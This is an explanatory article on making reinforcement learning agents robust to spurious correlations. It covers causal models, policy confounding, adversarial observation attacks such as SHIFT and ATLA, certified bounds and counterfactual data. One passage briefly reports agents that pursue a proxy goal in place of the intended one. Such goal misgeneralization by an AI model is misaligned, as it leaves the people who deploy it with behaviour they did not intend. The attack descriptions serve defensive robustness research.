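# Robust reinforcement learning against spurious correlations by state perturbation, counterfactual data and causal models

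## How a reinforcement learning agent comes to rely on the wrong features

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It receives observations and rewards, but no explanation of why an action was rewarded. Training therefore strengthens any use of the observations that correlates with high reward, even if the correlation is an accident of the training conditions. A spurious correlation like this is a statistical link between two variables that don't cause each other, and it can disappear when conditions change. An agent that relies on one can do very well in training and then fail when the link disappears.

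*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi et al., 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose sensors report how bright it is outside and how many vehicles are nearby. During training, the roads are busy by day and quiet at night. Neither brightness nor traffic causes the other. Both follow the daily cycle of sunlight and human activity, which the sensors do not report. A car trained under these conditions can learn to treat darkness as a sign of an empty road. When a special event then fills the streets one evening, the car drives in heavy traffic the way it learned to drive on empty roads.

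### The task as a Markov decision process

The standard model for such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). A state s is the information available to the agent at one moment, which here is the brightness, the nearby vehicles and the car's own speed. An action a is what the car does next, such as braking. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ follows when the car takes action a in state s, and the reward r(s, a) scores the step. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Ding and colleagues built a version of the example in Carla, a driving simulator. In their version, the state consists of 24 numbers and the action of two, and an episode runs for 100 steps.

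A policy π is the agent's rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The value function scores a policy by the total reward that it can expect to collect from a given state onward:

V^π(s) = E[ Σₖ r(sₖ, aₖ) | s₁ = s ]

The sum runs over the steps k of an episode, and E averages over the episodes that the policy produces. Many authors also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, usually below 1, to make them count for less. The related function Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. Training is a search for the policy with the highest value.

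Average reward does not distinguish a feature that causes the reward from one that only occurs alongside the cause. If every dark road in training is empty, a policy that reads the brightness can earn the same reward as one that counts the cars, so training does not favor counting cars. Most current systems compute the policy with a neural network, which makes reliance on brightness more likely. Suau (2025) points out in *Breaking Habits* that a network learns to ignore variables it does not need for estimating values and choosing actions. This is normally a benefit, since few tasks require every input, but the network learns which inputs are needed only from the training data.

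### Confounders, causal graphs and interventions

To say what went wrong in the driving example, one needs a description of what causes what. A structural causal model (SCM) supplies it as a set of equations, each of which gives one variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Let C stand for the daily round of sun and human activity, B for brightness and D for traffic density:

B = f₁(C, U₁)

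D = f₂(C, U₂)

The noise terms U₁ and U₂ cover everything else, such as a passing cloud or a closed lane. The causal graph of this model has arrows from C to B and from C to D, but none between B and D. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) call this shape a fork in their survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning*. C is a confounder, meaning a variable (often unobserved) that causes two others and so makes them correlate.

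An intervention sets a variable from outside. The notation do(B = dark) means that one strikes out the equation for brightness, writes "dark" in its place and leaves the other equations alone, as if someone had drawn a blanket over the sky at noon. Observing darkness and imposing it lead to different conclusions about traffic. In Ding and colleagues' simulated task there are many vehicles by day and none in the evening. Suppose that half the episodes take place by day. Then

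P(D = heavy | B = dark) = 0

P(D = heavy | do(B = dark)) = 1/2

The first line describes the pattern in the training data. The second holds because blacking out the sky does not affect the cars, so traffic stays heavy in the half of the episodes that take place by day. If the two quantities differ, at least part of the correlation is spurious.

An SCM can also be used to work out, from what happened on a particular drive, what would have happened if the car had braked and the noise had been the same. Such counterfactual data can't be collected, because the drive happened only once, so they have to be computed with a model.

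The nominal environment is the one used in training. A shifted environment is used for testing and changes some relation between variables. In Ding and colleagues' shifted version of the driving task, evenings are busy and days are empty, the reverse of the nominal environment. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with no protection against such changes, and set its reward in the nominal environment to 1.00. The same policy earned 0.56 in the shifted environment.

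Writers on causality in reinforcement learning often have a different confounder in mind, one that links the agent's action to its outcome. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the difference between observing and intervening as follows, with u for the hidden variable:

E[R | s, a] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s)

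One example is a doctor who gives aggressive treatment to the patients who seem most ill. Those patients do badly whatever the doctor does, so the records make a helpful treatment look harmful. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar case in an Atari game. A learner that sees only its near surroundings studies the recorded play of a demonstrator that saw the whole screen. Because the learner can't see the opponent's position, it overestimates the value of shots to the centre.

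Confounding of this kind arises mainly when an agent learns from other people's records. An agent that chooses its own actions is in effect carrying out interventions, which removes the hidden link between u and a. This does not solve the driving problem, because the car controls only its own braking. The correlation between the sky and the traffic remains however much the car practices.

### When the agent's policy is the confounder

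A spurious correlation can also arise without a hidden variable in the environment. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) described how an agent creates one by habitually following only certain trajectories, and named this policy confounding. The clearest case is a small gridworld called Key2Door, in the version Suau used in 2025.

The agent is in a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, with a key at the beginning and a door at the far end. At each step, the agent observes its location L and a variable X, which is 1 if it holds the key and 0 otherwise, and then moves left or right. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without the key, and it loses 0.01 for every step. In training, the agent always starts in cell 2. The best policy is to go left for the key and then right to the door.

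An agent that follows this policy is never in cells 3 to 6 without the key. From cell 3 onward, it can therefore ignore X and act on location alone without losing any reward. If it starts in cell 6 without the key, it moves right, reaches the door and earns nothing, even though its observation included the information it needed.

Suau measured how often the agent holds the key when it visits cell 6. Even when the agent moves at random, it has the key on 83.2 per cent of visits, since cell 2 lies closer to the key than to the door. The figure rises to 98.2 per cent when the agent picks the best action 70 per cent of the time, and to 99.9 per cent when it does so 90 per cent of the time. A better policy therefore produces fewer counterexamples. The error also reduces the expected return. Under the policy that acts correctly 90 per cent of the time, moving right from cell 6 without the key has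 a value of 0, while moving left, back towards the key, has a value of 0.759.

The formal definition uses the do-operator. Let Φ be a state representation, a function that keeps some of the variables in the state and discards the rest. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some states sₜ and sₜ₊₁ and some action aₜ, at least one of these inequalities holds:

R^π(Φ(sₜ), aₜ) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(sₜ)), aₜ)

P^π(Φ(sₜ₊₁) | Φ(sₜ), aₜ) ≠ P^π(Φ(sₜ₊₁) | do(Φ(sₜ)), aₜ)

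The left-hand sides cover only the states that the agent visits under π. The right-hand sides use do(Φ(sₜ)), which fixes the variables that Φ keeps and includes every state with the same values for those variables, whether or not the agent visits it.

If Φ contains only the agent's location, two states in the last cell share the value L = 6, one with the key and one without. Under the best policy, the agent visits only the state with the key, so the reward for moving right is 1. Under do(L = 6), both states are possible, and the reward is 1 with the key and 0 without it. The first inequality therefore holds, and the policy confounds the representation. (Suau's text gives the reward under do(L = 6) as plus or minus 1, which does not match this gridworld but fits an earlier example, the Frozen T-Maze.) The second inequality does not hold, because the next location depends only on the present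 location and the move.

A representation that satisfies both equalities for all states is a Markov state representation. It predicts rewards and transitions under any policy, and for Key2Door it must contain both L and X. Suau and colleagues prove that if a representation predicts correctly along the trajectories of one policy, but in some state uses only some of the variables that a minimal Markov representation needs, then that policy confounds the representation. The proof is by contradiction. Without confounding, the predictions would also hold in states the policy never visits, so the representation would be Markov and the minimal one would not have been minimal.

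Experiments in the Frozen T-Maze show agents learning to depend on the right feature and then losing that dependence as training continues. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour, which gives a reward of 1, while the wrong goal gives a reward of -1. Once the agent takes a separate path for each colour, its location reveals the signal and it no longer has to remember it. Suau and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that learns only from the current policy's own trajectories. They then put ice in the maze to push the agents off their paths. Performance on the icy version first rose along with performance in training, then fell as the agents settled on fixed routes. To check the explanation, the researchers replaced the remembered signal with the opposite colour and measured how much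 the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps of training, the swap had a large effect in one of the cells late on the route, but by 100,000 steps it had no effect there.

Suau and colleagues call the missing ability out-of-trajectory generalization and distinguish it from the wider problem of coping with a changed environment. In their example, an office robot normally fetches coffee by a direct corridor and enters the printer room only to make copies. When somebody blocks the corridor, the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy instead of coffee. The route through the printer room was always open, so this is not a new environment, as a wet floor would be. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts shifts by the part of the decision process that changes: the initial state, the transitions,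 the reward or the observation. Under this scheme, moving the start to cell 6 shifts only the initial state.

This difference affects the choice of remedy. A Key2Door agent that still explores sometimes walks from cell 2 to cell 6 without the key, so it can get the corrective experience in its training environment. The driving agent will never encounter a busy night in the nominal environment, whatever it does, so someone has to supply one by changing the environment, the data or the model.

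Suau and colleagues designed their gridworlds to expose policy confounding, and they leave open how often it matters in more realistic settings. They point to earlier findings that fit their account, including agents that beat deterministic Atari games by replaying memorised action sequences, and agents that use a game timer or background clouds as a cue for what to do next. The choice of algorithm also matters. In a later paper, Suau argues that the advantage function, which many algorithms already compute, weakens the effect.

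### Distraction and composition correlations

Making an agent ignore a misleading feature, such as brightness in the driving example, works only if that feature is useless for the task. Ding and colleagues therefore divide spurious correlations within the state into distraction correlations, which link a relevant part of the state to an irrelevant one, and composition correlations, which link two relevant parts. They built four tasks of each kind, half of them in Carla and half in Robosuite, a robot arm simulator. The last column below gives plain SAC's reward in the shifted environment, scaled so that its reward in the nominal environment is 1.00.

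| Task | Kind | Link in the nominal environment | Shifted environment | SAC reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Distraction | Many vehicles by day, none in the evening | Pairing swapped | 0.56 |
| CarType | Distraction | Trucks slow, motorcycles fast | Trucks fast, motorcycles slow | 0.63 |
| Lift | Distraction | Cube green on the left, red on the right | Colours swapped | 0.58 |
| Wipe | Distraction | Direction of the dirty strip matches the side on which a cube lies | Sides swapped | 0.16 |
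| Stack | Composition | Cube and plate on the same side of the table | Cube and plate on opposite sides | 0.26 |
| Door | Composition | Handle low on a near door, high on a far one | Heights swapped | 0.08 |
| Behavior | Composition | The other car always accelerates | The other car slows down and blocks | 0.13 |
| Crossing | Composition | Pedestrian crosses when the light is green | Pedestrian crosses when it is red | 0.81 |

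In Lift, the colour of the cube does not affect how to pick it up, so a policy without access to colour would perform just as well. In Door, the robot needs to know both where the door is and how high the handle sits. A policy that observed only one of these could infer the other in the nominal environment, but in the shifted environment, relying on this spurious correlation would send the arm to the wrong place. The robot therefore needs to respond to the actual value of each feature, in combinations it never saw in training.

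Ding and colleagues added a penalty to SAC on the first-layer weights of its networks to push the agent to use fewer inputs. The penalty improved robustness to distraction correlations but not to composition correlations. Key2Door has a composition correlation, since location and key both matter, and its agent was already ignoring too much.

The rewards in the table show that the type of correlation does not determine how much reward is lost. Crossing, a composition task, lost the least, and Wipe, a distraction task, lost more than four fifths of its reward. The tests are also severe, because in most of these tasks the correlation always holds during training and is then reversed. A real road at night has a few cars on it, which would give the agent some evidence against the shortcut.

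Distraction correlations also occur outside driving and robotics. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that language-model agents call a search tool on a mathematics question when it contains a formatting cue that accompanied search questions in training. The correlation can also be between two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents trained in settings where a proxy goal and the intended goal reward similar behaviour. Such an agent may pursue the proxy goal when the two goals reward different behaviour.

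### What counts as added complexity

Every remedy adds something to the plain algorithm, and a fair comparison has to account for all the additions. Ding and colleagues' own method illustrates most of them. It solves what they call a robust state-confounded MDP by guarding against changes in the hidden common cause.

- Assumptions about the environment. Deng and colleagues make additional assumptions or prior knowledge part of the very definition of causal reinforcement learning. An assumption takes no computing time, but a guarantee that rests on it fails when it is false. Ding and colleagues assume, for example, that the confounder affects the state and leaves the reward function alone.
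- Extra networks or models beside the policy and the value function. Their method trains a model of the environment with a causal graph inside it. For the Brightness task the graph has room for 650 arrows, from 26 inputs to 25 outputs. For Stack, with its longer state, the number is 12,654.
- Computation, meaning the time and memory that each training step takes.
- Samples, meaning the steps in the environment that the agent needs before it performs well. The method reaches rewards similar to those of SAC in the nominal environments, but more slowly.
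- Settings to tune. One of theirs is the share of training data to alter. At 1 per cent the method gave no robustness, and above 80 per cent performance dropped in the nominal and shifted environments alike.
- Reward lost in the nominal environment. On Brightness the method earned 0.92 there against 1.00 for SAC, although the first figure varied by 0.31 and the loss may not be real. Where deployment resembles training, users bear this cost all the time, while the robustness pays off only when conditions shift.

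## Training against perturbed states

An engineer who does not know which features of the state are misleading can still train an agent to withstand small changes in all of them. The engineer alters the state, or the agent's observation of it, during training, and the agent has to earn reward despite these state perturbations.

A cue influences a policy's action only if changing the cue changes the action. If the action stays the same under every change in a set, no cue that varies within that set influences it, whether or not anyone has identified the cue. Training against perturbed states therefore requires a description of the changes to guard against, but no causal graph or list of irrelevant features. A search for the most harmful change may also find weaknesses that designers would not have anticipated.

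The argument holds only if the set contains the changes that will occur in deployment and the right action stays the same under them.

### Worst cases over transition probabilities

A robust MDP guards against changes in how the environment responds. It replaces the single transition function P with an uncertainty set 𝒰, which holds all the transition functions that the engineer considers possible. The policy must do well under the worst of them:

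max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒰} E[ Σₖ γᵏ r(sₖ, aₖ) ]

Suppose a car can drive fast or slowly on a dark road. Driving fast earns a reward of 10 if the road is empty and −100 if there is traffic, while driving slowly always earns 4. If the road was empty 95 per cent of the time in training, driving fast has an expected reward of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 and is the better choice. If the uncertainty set lets the probability of an empty road fall to 0.90, the worst-case expected reward for driving fast is 9 − 10 = −1, so the robust policy is to drive slowly.

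Much of the theory, which goes back to Nilim and El Ghaoui in 2004 and Iyengar in 2005, assumes a rectangular uncertainty set. In a rectangular set, the transition probabilities for one state and action can take their worst values whatever the probabilities elsewhere are. The set is then a product of smaller sets 𝒰(s, a), and the worst case follows from a recursion, one step at a time:

V(s) = max_a { r(s, a) + γ min_{p ∈ 𝒰(s, a)} Σ_{s′} p(s′) V(s′) }

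Without this kind of structure, the recursion fails and the problem becomes much harder to compute. But rectangular sets also contain combinations that could never occur. Suppose a crowd gathers on one of two stretches of road and delays the car there by 20 minutes, while a detour around both stretches takes 30 minutes longer than the direct road without a crowd. The crowd can't be on both stretches, so it adds at most 20 minutes to the direct road, which is the better choice. A rectangular set treats the stretches separately and allows a delay on each, so the worst case becomes 40 minutes and the car takes the detour. The same problem arises with spurious correlations, because a hidden common cause changes several parts of the environment together and a rectangular set leaves out the link between them.

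Many methods let 𝒰(s, a) contain every distribution within some distance of the one seen in training, and the choice of distance affects which changes the set includes. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the altered distribution from the original. An event with zero probability in training then has zero probability throughout the set, so the set includes no busy nights if training had none. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, lets probability move to a busy night. But it also lets the same amount move to any other state, however unrealistic, and the policy has to guard against all of these changes.

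### Altering only what the agent observes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, studied a different kind of change, in which the agent's observation is altered but the true state is not. In their example, a car with an inaccurate satellite positioning reading plans its route from the wrong place and may hit a wall. They defined the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), which adds to the ordinary MDP a set B(s) of permitted false observations for each state s. An adversary picks an observation ŝ from B(s), and the agent chooses its action based on ŝ. The environment then moves on from the true state s.

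For a fixed policy π, the value under the worst adversary satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ]

The false observation ŝ appears only inside the policy, and the transition probabilities and reward depend on the true state. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the worst-case value, so one can compute how badly a given policy may do.

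Finding the best policy is harder, because an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best in every state. A gain in one state can require a loss in another. Zhang and colleagues proved this with a three-state example in which the adversary can make the policy that would be best without an adversary choose wrongly in every state and earn no reward. A policy that acts at random still earns some reward, because false observations do not affect it.

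They therefore looked for a bound on the damage. Let V(s) be the policy's value with accurate observations and D_TV the total variation distance. Then

max_s [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ α · max_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} D_TV( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) )

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|. If false observations barely change the action probabilities, they can barely reduce the value. The constant is very large, however. With a discount factor of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, while the two values can differ by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is informative only if the action probabilities move by about 1 per cent or less. It gives a reason to keep the policy steady, but it is too loose to serve as a guarantee in practice.

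To keep the policy steady, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty, or regulariser, to the training objective. For PPO, whose policy outputs a mean action μ(s) and adds random noise with standard deviation σⱼ to each component j, the penalty is

½ Σₛ max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σⱼ ( μⱼ(ŝ) − μⱼ(s) )² / σⱼ²

Each update then works as follows:

1. The agent collects a batch of states by acting in the environment as usual.
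2. For each state s, the algorithm searches B(s) for the false observation that changes the mean action most.
3. It multiplies the resulting penalty by a weight κ and adds it to PPO's ordinary loss.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the total.

A gradient search in step 2 can't start at s, because the penalty is smallest there and its gradient is zero. One solution adds random noise to the search steps. Another, convex relaxation, computes an upper limit on how much the network's output can change within B(s), and training reduces that limit. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the penalty to two other standard algorithms. For DDPG, which outputs a single action without noise, the penalty measures the distance between the actions for s and ŝ. For deep Q-networks (DQN), which take the action with the highest estimated value, it applies when a false observation could raise another action's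 estimated value above that of the chosen action, or close to it.

The 2020 experiments used simulated robots and allowed the adversary to change each normalised input by at most a fixed amount ε. On Humanoid, plain PPO's reward was 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. The penalty raised these rewards to 6,624 and 6,074. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the penalty raised the reward under attack from 733 to 1,403, still only 40 per cent of the same agent's reward without an attack. Attacking the agent during half of PPO's training steps, the more obvious remedy, produced a Hopper agent whose reward was only 174 even without an attack.

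### Training the agent and its adversary in turn

A policy can be unsafe even when its network is steady. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed this in a gridworld small enough to solve exactly with a table instead of a neural network. The best policy reaches the target easily, but an adversary that reports a neighbouring cell instead of the true one can make the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. The policy is vulnerable because it treats the reported position as correct.

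Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) is based on two facts about the SA-MDP. If the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its action is the false observation and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Any standard algorithm can train the adversary without access to the agent's network internals. If the adversary is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which one observation does not reveal the whole state but earlier observations help to infer it. In the gridworld, a policy with a small memory almost cancelled the attack.

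ATLA alternates between these two problems. It first trains the agent on observations altered by a frozen adversary, then freezes the agent and trains the adversary. The adversary proposes a change Δ to the state s, the algorithm clips s + Δ to keep it inside B(s), and the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. In the experiments, each turn consisted of one update. The agent could also use an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

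The table gives rewards on two simulated robots, without any attack and under the strongest of six types of attack. For each method, the researchers trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

| Method | Ant, no attack | Ant, attacked | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| PPO with the 2020 penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
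| ATLA without memory | 4,894 | 33 | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

The penalty alone halved the undisturbed reward on HalfCheetah. Combined with ATLA, it produced the most robust agents and kept most of the undisturbed reward. Tests with the learned adversary also showed that earlier tests had been too mild. Plain PPO on Ant earned a reward of 268 under the strongest attack of 2020, but the learned adversary made the robot walk backwards. A score measured under attack is only an upper limit on the worst-case score, since a better adversary may reduce it further.

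These tests measure resistance to false observations. Ding and colleagues later ran ATLA on their spurious-correlation tasks, and those scores are best discussed alongside their own method.

### Random noise and image augmentation

Perturbing states at random takes less computation than searching for the worst case. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (Gao, Zhao and Liu, 2026) compares several random perturbations for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of records. One adds noise to each state, s* = s + N(0, 0.1²). Another multiplies the state by a random number between 0.9 and 1.1.

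Neither noise nor scaling helped overall. Using a tenth of the usual data, the unaugmented algorithm scored 529.6 in total over twelve datasets, against 525.4 with noise and 502.7 with scaling. Noise raised the score on one Hopper dataset from 66.4 to 89.7 but lowered it on a HalfCheetah dataset from 40.5 to 20.0. Gao and colleagues' own method reached about 620 by blending each recorded step only with a close neighbour. This keeps the new data close to the old, so the method is not designed to produce combinations that the records lack.

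Random noise is also a weak test of robustness. In the 2020 experiments on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, plain PPO scored 4,620 without perturbation, 4,480 under random noise and 914 under the strongest attack of the same size.

With camera images, designers can use larger changes, such as cropping, shifting or recolouring. Recolouring could break the link between colour and position in Ding and colleagues' Lift task, but the designer would have to know that colour is irrelevant there. If the robot had to sort cubes by colour, recolouring would destroy the information it needs.

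### The driving example in numbers

The driving example shows how a spurious correlation affects the two premises. Suppose brightness is 0.9 by day and 0.1 at night, and traffic density is 0.8 when heavy and 0.2 when light. In training, the car drives only on busy days (0.9, 0.8) and quiet nights (0.1, 0.2). At test time, it drives on a busy night (0.1, 0.8).

Suppose a policy drives fast whenever brightness is below 0.5, and the adversary can change each observed number by up to 0.05. The car then observes a brightness between 0.05 and 0.15 at night and between 0.85 and 0.95 by day, so the perturbation never changes its action. The penalty is zero, yet the policy still drives fast into traffic on a busy night. A policy that uses traffic density instead also has zero penalty and earns the same reward in training, so the objective doesn't favour it over the brightness policy.

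The penalty can even be smaller for some policies that use the wrong feature. Suppose the chosen speed is a linear function of the inputs and must differ by 1 between day and night. If the policy uses only brightness, its weight has magnitude 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a change of 0.05 in brightness changes the speed by 0.0625. If it uses only traffic, the magnitude is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, and the same change in traffic changes the speed by 0.083. The penalty is smaller for brightness because the brightness values for day and night differ by 0.8, while the values for heavy and light traffic differ by only 0.6.

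A larger radius does not solve the problem. The adversary needs a radius of 0.8 to make night look like day. With that radius it can also make light traffic look heavy, since those values differ by only 0.6. The agent can no longer rely on either input and has to choose one speed for all conditions. It may drive slowly everywhere, which is safe but gives up the reward for driving fast on an empty road.

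Training against false reports of traffic also rewards the wrong behavior for this purpose, because the correct action in an SA-MDP depends on the true state. If the true state is a quiet night and the adversary reports (0.1, 0.8), the agent earns more by ignoring the report and driving fast. On a real busy night, the agent receives the same observation and should slow down.

An engineer could set a separate radius for each input, such as 0.8 for brightness and 0.05 for traffic, so that the policy has to rely on traffic instead of the brightness shortcut. But choosing those radii requires knowing that brightness is irrelevant, which is the causal knowledge the approach was meant to do without. Even with that knowledge, separate radii help only with distraction correlations. In a composition task such as Door, the robot needs both inputs, so neither can have a large radius.

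### Perturbations that change what an image shows

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many defences for agents that use camera images look strong because the attacks used to test them barely change what an image shows. In a simulated street scene, a standard attack may change the brightness of every pixel by up to 15 levels out of 255. This makes the picture visibly grainy but doesn't move the pedestrians.

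Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic image in small steps. They train it on clean recordings to produce the next image from the recent history. During an attack, two further signals guide each step. One pushes the image towards an observation that makes the agent choose a low-value action for the true state. The other uses a network trained on clean images to keep the result realistic. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and can remove a pedestrian from the picture. SHIFT-I continues from the false images already shown and can make it look as if the car has passed a crossing it has not yet reached.

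SHIFT was tested on Freeway, an Atari game in which an undisturbed agent scores 34.1. With DP-DQN, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean up the agent's observations, an agent still scored 29.0 under the standard attack with 15 levels, but 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. The standard attack changed the agent's action on 3 per cent of steps, and SHIFT-I changed it on 51 per cent.

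The 2020 penalty, which keeps the agent steady under small pixel changes, gave some protection against SHIFT's changes of meaning on Freeway but none in the AirSim driving simulator. On Freeway, SHIFT-O reduced the score of plain DQN to 1.2 and that of DQN with the penalty only to 19.4. In AirSim, where an undisturbed agent scores 40.3, plain DQN fell to 9.8 and DQN with the penalty to 5.4.

SHIFT is an attack and offers no training method. It needs a separate diffusion model for each environment, and the attacker must know the true state and the agent's policy. It also removes the pedestrian from the observation while the pedestrian is still on the road, and no policy can be expected to brake for someone it cannot observe. SHIFT would also leave a gap as a source of training data, because Sun and colleagues aim for images close to states that some policy could reach in the original environment.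 Those states do not include a busy night if the training environment never contains one.

### Changing the true state

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, changed the environment itself. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Before a round starts, an adversary can make up to three changes. Each change puts an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot. The changes are real and the agent sees them correctly, so it can learn to respond to them.

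Training directly from the altered starts can fail, because an agent that never serves a soup earns no reward to learn from. Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT) therefore begins with a supervised stage, in which the agent learns to keep its old behaviour in the normal kitchen and to behave similarly, though less rigidly, in the altered ones. The agent then trains with ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture of normal and altered starts.

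The table compares BAT with three alternatives in three of the six kitchens. RADIAL is an earlier method that trains against small changes to the observation. "Varied starts" means ordinary training on the same mixture of starts that BAT uses. Each cell gives two mean scores, first without an attack and then under attack.

| Training | Coordination Ring | Cross | Double Counters |
|---|---|---|---|
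| Extra training, no defence | 342 / 37 | 400 / 5 | 305 / 9 |
| RADIAL | 274 / 103 | 288 / 51 | 218 / 53 |
| Varied starts | 312 / 221 | 392 / 91 | 331 / 88 |
| BAT | 373 / 197 | 460 / 196 | 353 / 99 |

RADIAL helped somewhat but considerably reduced reward in the normal kitchen. Its perturbation limit of 1/255 is designed for pixel noise and poorly suited to changes such as an extra onion. Training with varied starts did much better than RADIAL under attack in all three kitchens and beat BAT in Coordination Ring, so much of the benefit seems to come simply from the agent experiencing altered kitchens. BAT's supervised stage made the largest difference in Cross.

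These results are most relevant to policy confounding. Wang and Liu require each altered state to be reachable by playing from the normal start, though the agent usually did not reach these states. Similarly, a Key2Door agent placed in cell 6 without the key starts in a state it could have reached but usually did not. The driving agent's case differs because it can't reach a busy night in training.

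BAT's first stage would also cause trouble for a car on a busy night, because the old behaviour is to drive fast and the second stage would have to undo it. In Wang and Liu's cooking game, the old behaviour is a reasonable place to start because they assume that the added objects do not directly hinder the cooks. The evidence for BAT so far comes from this one two-dimensional game with a few movable objects. Someone also has to decide which changes the adversary may make, and wider randomisation of the training environment requires a similar decision.

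### Certified lower bounds

Testing a policy against some attacks does not rule out a stronger one. Certification methods prove a lower bound on the expected reward under any permitted perturbation. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends a line of such methods. One of the earliest, CARRL (2020), computes a guaranteed minimum value for each action over all the states the observation might represent, and takes the action with the highest minimum.

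Li and colleagues certify a smoothed policy, which adds random Gaussian noise to each observation before it acts. An adversary who shifts the observation by δ then only shifts the centre of the noise. If the noise is wide compared with the shift, the agent receives almost the same range of inputs as before. When the components of δ add up to at most ε in absolute value, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the total variation distance between the two noisy observations is at most

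2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

In the driving example, a shift of 0.05 in brightness and a σ of 0.1 give a distance of about 0.20. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward can fall by at most that amount, so a policy that averages 0.90 is guaranteed at least 0.70. For a shift of 0.8, the distance is above 0.999 and the guarantee is useless. Reducing the distance to 0.20 would require a σ of 1.6, and that much noise in every input would hide the difference between light and heavy traffic.

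Li and colleagues use a more refined calculation. They consider all distributions over whole episodes that lie within a fixed divergence of the undisturbed distribution, and reduce the search for the worst one to an optimisation over two numbers. They make the estimates from sampled episodes, with a margin that makes the bound hold with at least 99 per cent probability.

Their main addition is risk aversion. In place of the expected total reward G, they certify

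(1/β) log E[ exp(βG) ], with β < 0

For small β this is close to the mean of G minus a penalty on its variance. In experiments on two standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, agents trained with some risk aversion generally had higher certified bounds than agents trained on expected reward alone, especially when the adversary had a large budget. Too much risk aversion made the policies overly cautious and lowered the bounds again.

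The derivation assumes that the adversary alters only the first observation. Li and colleagues justify this by arguing that the first change affects everything that follows, but a sensor that stays wrong for a whole episode does not directly fit the assumption. They also compute the certificate from episodes sampled in the original environment. A car that speeds up in the dark does well in those episodes, so it can receive a high certified bound even though none of them contains a busy night.

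## Generating counterfactual experience

If a car's training data covers only busy days and quiet nights, it contains no examples of heavy traffic at night, and perturbing the car's observations does not add any. A more direct remedy is to add busy nights and quiet days to the data.

The earlier driving example shows how counterfactual data affects training. Driving fast earns 10 on an empty road and −100 in traffic, while driving slowly always earns 4. If half the records are busy days and half are quiet nights, a policy that drives fast only in the dark averages 7, as does one that drives fast only when it observes few vehicles. If busy nights and quiet days are added so that all four combinations are equally common, the brightness policy's average falls to (10 − 100 + 4 + 4)/4 = −20.5. The traffic policy still averages 7, so training now favours the right feature. Adding missing combinations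 also helps with composition correlations. For example, practising on near doors with high handles gives a robot a reason to respond to both distance and height.

Counterfactual experience is hard to generate because a training example needs an outcome as well as a state. An engineer can darken a recorded driving image with one line of code, but also has to know how the other cars would have moved and what reward would have followed. Counterfactual methods compute these outcomes from recorded ones.

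### Inferring the noise, changing a variable and predicting

Judea Pearl's standard procedure for counterfactuals has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Suppose a car's next speed follows the equation

v′ = v − 5b + U

where v is its present speed in metres per second, b is the brake setting between 0 and 1, and U is a noise term for slope, wind and everything else. On one recorded step the car was travelling at 15, braked lightly with b = 0.2 and slowed to 13.5. The question is how fast it would have been going if it had braked hard.

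1. Abduction infers the noise. The equation without noise gives 15 − 1 = 14, so U was −0.5, perhaps because the road was rising.
2. Action changes the variable. It sets b to 0.8, whatever rule the car was following.
3. Prediction computes the outcome with the same noise: v′ = 15 − 4 − 0.5 = 10.5.

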